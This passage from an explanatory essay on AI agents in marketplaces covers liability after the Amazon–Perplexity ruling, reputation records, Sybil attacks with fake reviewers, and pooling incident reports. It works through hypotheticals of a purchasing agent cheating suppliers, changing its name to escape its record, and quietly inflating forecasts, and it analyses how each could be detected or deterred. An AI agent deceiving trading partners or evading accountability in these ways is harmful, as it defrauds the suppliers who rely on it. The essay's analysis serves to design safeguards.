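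The court held that, on the evidence so far, the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that this depended on how the product works. The agent sent screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions, but only the user's computer communicated with Amazon. The result might differ for an agent that runs entirely on its developer's servers. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), but the case continues.

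The ruling fits the idea that an agent's acts count as those of the person it acts for, which would help a supplier with a claim against the factory. But it concerns computer access and doesn't settle who pays when an agent breaks a contract or carelessly causes a loss.

To show that the factory was negligent, the supplier would normally have to show that a reasonable company would have acted differently, for example by testing the agent first. That is hard to show without an accepted test. A claim for breaking an exact promise avoids this problem, because the factory owes compensation however careful it was.

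Many losses are also too small to pursue. If a claim costs £2,000 to bring, an agent can cheat each supplier out of £1,500 with little risk. Cheap arbitration by the marketplace would probably protect suppliers from such losses better than the courts would.

### Leaving a bad record behind

A reputation record costs less than a lawsuit. A supplier can look up how an agent has treated others and refuse to trade if the record is bad. Reid and colleagues note that reputation depends on persistent identity, since an agent that can return under a new name can defect without consequence.

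In the bracket trade, an agent that cheats a new honest partner every month and then changes its name earns 5 a month instead of 3. A marketplace could make every new name wait a month before trading. The cheat would then earn 5 every two months, or 2.5 a month, so honesty would pay better. But honest newcomers would also lose a month of business.

An agent can also use new names to build a good record, as with the coordinated fake reviewers on ERC-8004's registers. This is called a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook. They recommend tying every agent to a verified principal, so that a reputation system can discard praise from the same source. Language models that summarize reviews may also give praise too much weight. No reputation system in use had solved both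 problems by August 2026.

For a factory and its supplier, the record should be attached to each company rather than to its agent. A factory has premises, a bank account and customers, so it can't easily take on a new identity. Its record also carries over when the model is updated or the prompt is edited, because the factory is responsible for whatever agent it runs. The record is a weaker guide to how the latest version of the agent will behave, but it gives the factory a reason to check a new version before switching to it.

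Records may also help less than one would expect. In *CoopEval*, models cooperated much less when they changed partners and could see each partner's recent moves than when they kept the same partner. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history yet. Showing them more of the past made the results worse, so a marketplace should test how agents use its records before relying on those records.

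### Pooling incident reports

Some misconduct is invisible to any one victim. Suppose honest forecasts for brackets miss by about 20% in a typical month, and the purchasing agent inflates every forecast by 15%. After three months, the standard error of one supplier's average is about 12 percentage points, so the excess could easily be chance. If ten suppliers pooled their 30 forecasts, the standard error would be under 4 points and the inflation would be obvious, unless something like a fall in demand had affected all the forecasts at once.

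Reid and colleagues recommend requiring organizations that share a marketplace to report incidents to one another, and asking those on the open internet to do so voluntarily. Safety laws won't require these reports, since their reporting duties concern much graver events. The suppliers in this example are competitors, so a neutral body should hold the data. Otherwise, a scheme for catching dishonest buyers could help the suppliers coordinate prices.

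The number of complaints means little unless the number of deals is also known. A rival could file false complaints, so the neutral body would have to check them against signed records. Even so, a marketplace could learn from a few well-documented incidents which specific promises to add to its terms.

### Does the penalty reach the agent?

An agent bears no real consequences for breaking a rule. The models in *CoopEval* could respond to a contract because the prompt described the payments and told them to maximize their points. A deployed purchasing agent may not know that cancelling an order costs the factory money. The factory has to state this in the agent's instructions and check that it changes the agent's behavior, or choose another agent.

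Liability would at least give the factory its own reason to pay for a good test of cooperativeness. In the market for agents described earlier, buying an uncooperative agent saved the factory 5 and cost its suppliers 6. If the factory had to compensate its suppliers for their loss with probability *q*, it would prefer the cooperative agent once 6*q* exceeded 5, or once suppliers recovered their losses more than about 83% of the time. It would then want to know which agents were cooperative before buying one.
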